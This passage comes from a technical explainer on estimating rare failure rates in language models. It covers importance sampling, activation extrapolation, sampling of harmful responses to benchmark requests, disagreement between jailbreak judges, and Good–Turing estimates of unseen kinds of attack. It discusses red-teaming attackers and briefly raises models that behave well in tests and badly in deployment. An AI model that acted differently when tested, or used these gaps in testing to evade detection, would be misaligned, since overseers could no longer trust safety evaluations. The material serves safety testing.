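3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the unwanted output.

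Suppose an output occurs only when both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of one in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the output's probability is one in 100 million. Among 65,536 prompts, each unusual value appears six or seven times, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations of the two parts produce the output. This gives the correct probability, even though probably none of the actual prompts produced the output. But the parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, and then the estimate can be wrong.

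Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three small models. The event to predict was that the model's most likely next word-piece would be a particular rare one, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion prompts and gave each method about 65,536. The table shows the average loss, where zero is perfect:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
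|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each word-piece chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling over whole prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better at every size, although neither approach was accurate. A tester who always overestimated the probability by a factor of 11 would get a loss of 1.48, and a factor of about 36 would give 2.62. Activation extrapolation improved with more prompts but levelled off before it caught up with importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem.

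In the whole-prompt version, $q$ has the same form as the failure distribution $p^*$ but uses the model's score for the rare output instead of the judge's score. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can serve as $q$ if testers can calculate the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. They still see a use for activation extrapolation because a search may be unable to find a failure that exists. For example, if a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, finding a prompt that leads to a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

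Importance sampling needs a formula for the prompt distribution $p$. Wu and Hilton used eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each word-piece is independent of the others. A tester could use an ordinary language model as $p$, since it assigns a probability to every prompt, but nobody has such a formula for what an airline's customers will type.

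### Rare failures on a single prompt

A single prompt's failure rate can also be too low to measure easily. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, without any jailbreak. They first took one response to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 responses per request with the usual randomness.

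| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Whether these requests are failure prompts depends on how often a prompt must fail to count as one. If the threshold is half the time, a prompt that just meets it still passes a single random try half the time. A developer whose model answers millions of prompts a day might set the threshold at one failure in 1,000, and a prompt at that threshold passes a single try 99.9% of the time. If the model always chooses the most likely word, testing can miss even common failures, because the model gives the same response to a prompt every time.

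The pattern also appears in newer models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) examined prompts for which the model's most likely opening led to no harmful continuation. At least one of the 100 most likely openings was high-risk for 53.1% of these prompts with Gemma 3, 68.1% with Gemma 4 and 34.5% with Qwen 3.8.

A judge's false alarms matter more as testers sample more responses. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of perfectly safe prompts in a test like Angell and colleagues'. Their judge must have had a lower error rate on Olmo, where it flagged at least one response to only 17.9% of prompts, but its error rate may differ between models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests and measured the share of requests with at least one success. That share was 100% according to a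 judge that looked for refusal phrases, 80% and 50% according to two other automated judges, and about 42% according to manual inspection. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges rated the same 12 million responses. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%, but only 0.12% were flagged by both.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the responses. They make an unsafe version of the target model by altering its internal activity, sample responses from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original was to produce it. With 500 responses, they can estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial models.

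Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, try to find these rare responses without estimating their probability. Their method starts 1,024 responses to a prompt, stops each after 64 word-pieces, and keeps 256 that are fluent and differ in meaning. It extends those and selects again until 16 or 64 remain. Averaged over four models and four test collections, 16 selected responses included a failure for 83% of prompts, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary responses and 96.5% for 1,024 ordinary responses.

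The selection doesn't use a judge, so it can keep kinds of failure that a judge would overlook, although a judge still has to recognise them at the end. But the success rate no longer measures how often users will see a failure. For one Llama 2 model on AdvBench prompts, 16 selected responses included a failure 77% of the time, while 16 ordinary responses, which are what a user who asks 16 times would get, included one 9% of the time.

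An estimate of $r(x)$ applies to one prompt in one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The worst rewording of one request raised Phi-4's estimated failure rate from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers used 30% of the rewordings to accurately forecast the worst failure rates among the other 70%. They appear to have split the rewordings at random, which would put rewordings of almost every request in both groups. The forecasts would then cover new wordings of known requests, but not new kinds of request.

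### Counting the kinds that appear once

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch butterflies and want to know how many species they have missed. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, species that appear only once or twice in a sample carry information about those that don't appear at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the best-known estimate while breaking German ciphers in the 1940s. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among $n$ observations, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the unseen share is

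$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Suppose an attacker model has produced 1,000 successful attacks, and testers sort them into kinds. If 30 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is 30/1,000, or 3%.

This works because 30 of the 1,000 attacks are the only ones of their kind, so each of them would have been new if it had come last. If the attacks are independent draws from one distribution, each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last, so about 3% of draws at this stage produce a new kind of attack.

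The 3% is a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't give the number of missing kinds. A related formula by Good and Toulmin estimates how many new kinds a second sample of the same size would contain. It subtracts the number of kinds that appeared an even number of times from the number that appeared an odd number of times. With 60 kinds in the odd group and 42 in the even group, the next 1,000 successful attacks should include about 18 new kinds. Neither formula estimates how harmful the new kinds are.

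Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate in *fuzzing*, where one program feeds random inputs to another and records each new kind of behaviour. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a use of it on language model failures, although the necessary data often exist. In the *Stable-GFlowNet* experiments, almost every success of the attacker Jailbreak-R1 formed its own cluster, so its estimated unseen share is close to 100%. Stable-GFlowNet had about 948 successes in 134 clusters, so its estimated unseen share is 14% or less.

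These figures depend on how the team clustered the failures into kinds. If every differently worded prompt counts as its own kind, the unseen share is always near 100%, and if all failures count as one kind, it is zero. The attacks also have to be independent. If a crowdworker reuses a template 25 times, a kind of failure that would have appeared once appears 25 times, which lowers the estimate. An attacker that is still training changes its distribution of prompts, and one rewarded for novelty avoids repeating itself. The estimate works best for an attacker that has finished training and writes each prompt independently of the others.

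Even then, the estimate applies only to that attacker. If $q(k)$ is the share of an attacker's successes that belong to kind $k$, the unseen share is

$$\sum_{k\ \text{unseen}} q(k)$$

Another attacker has different values of $q(k)$, so the same collection leaves a different share of its successes unseen. Suppose the 1,000 attacks came from the fitted attacker in the four-mode example, which writes almost only bereavement stories and questions about mixed fares. Testers have sorted these into finer kinds, 30 of which appear once. The estimate of 3% may be exactly right for this attacker's next success. But questions in an untranslated language and staff messages make up 20% of $p^*$, and the collection contains neither. For a second attacker that only poses as staff, the unseen share is 100%.

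Running this attacker for longer would eventually bring the estimate close to zero but leave the 20% almost untouched. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to switch to another attacker. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm that keeps a separate Good–Turing estimate for each of several sources, called experts, and uses these estimates to decide which source to query next. Red-teamers could do the same with several attackers, but they would still learn nothing about an attacker they don't have.

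### Carrying an estimate over to other prompts

If the test prompts were a random sample of recent customer messages, the Good–Turing estimate and extrapolation from the worst prompts would apply to customers who ask similar questions, but not to an attacker who studies the model and adapts.

Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious approach for models that might behave well in tests and badly in deployment. Testers would construct a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment prompt some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic response under it. Multiplying that chance by $C$, the largest factor by which any prompt is more likely in deployment than in the test, would again bound the chance in deployment. Even with $C=3{,}000$, a failure rate of one in a billion under the wide distribution would limit the rate in deployment to three in a million.

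Testers would need trustworthy estimates of very small failure probabilities. Importance sampling has to find failures before it can count them, so it could miss the prompts that matter. Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding failures, but Wu and Hilton tested it only on models with at most four layers, where its estimates were worse than those from importance sampling.
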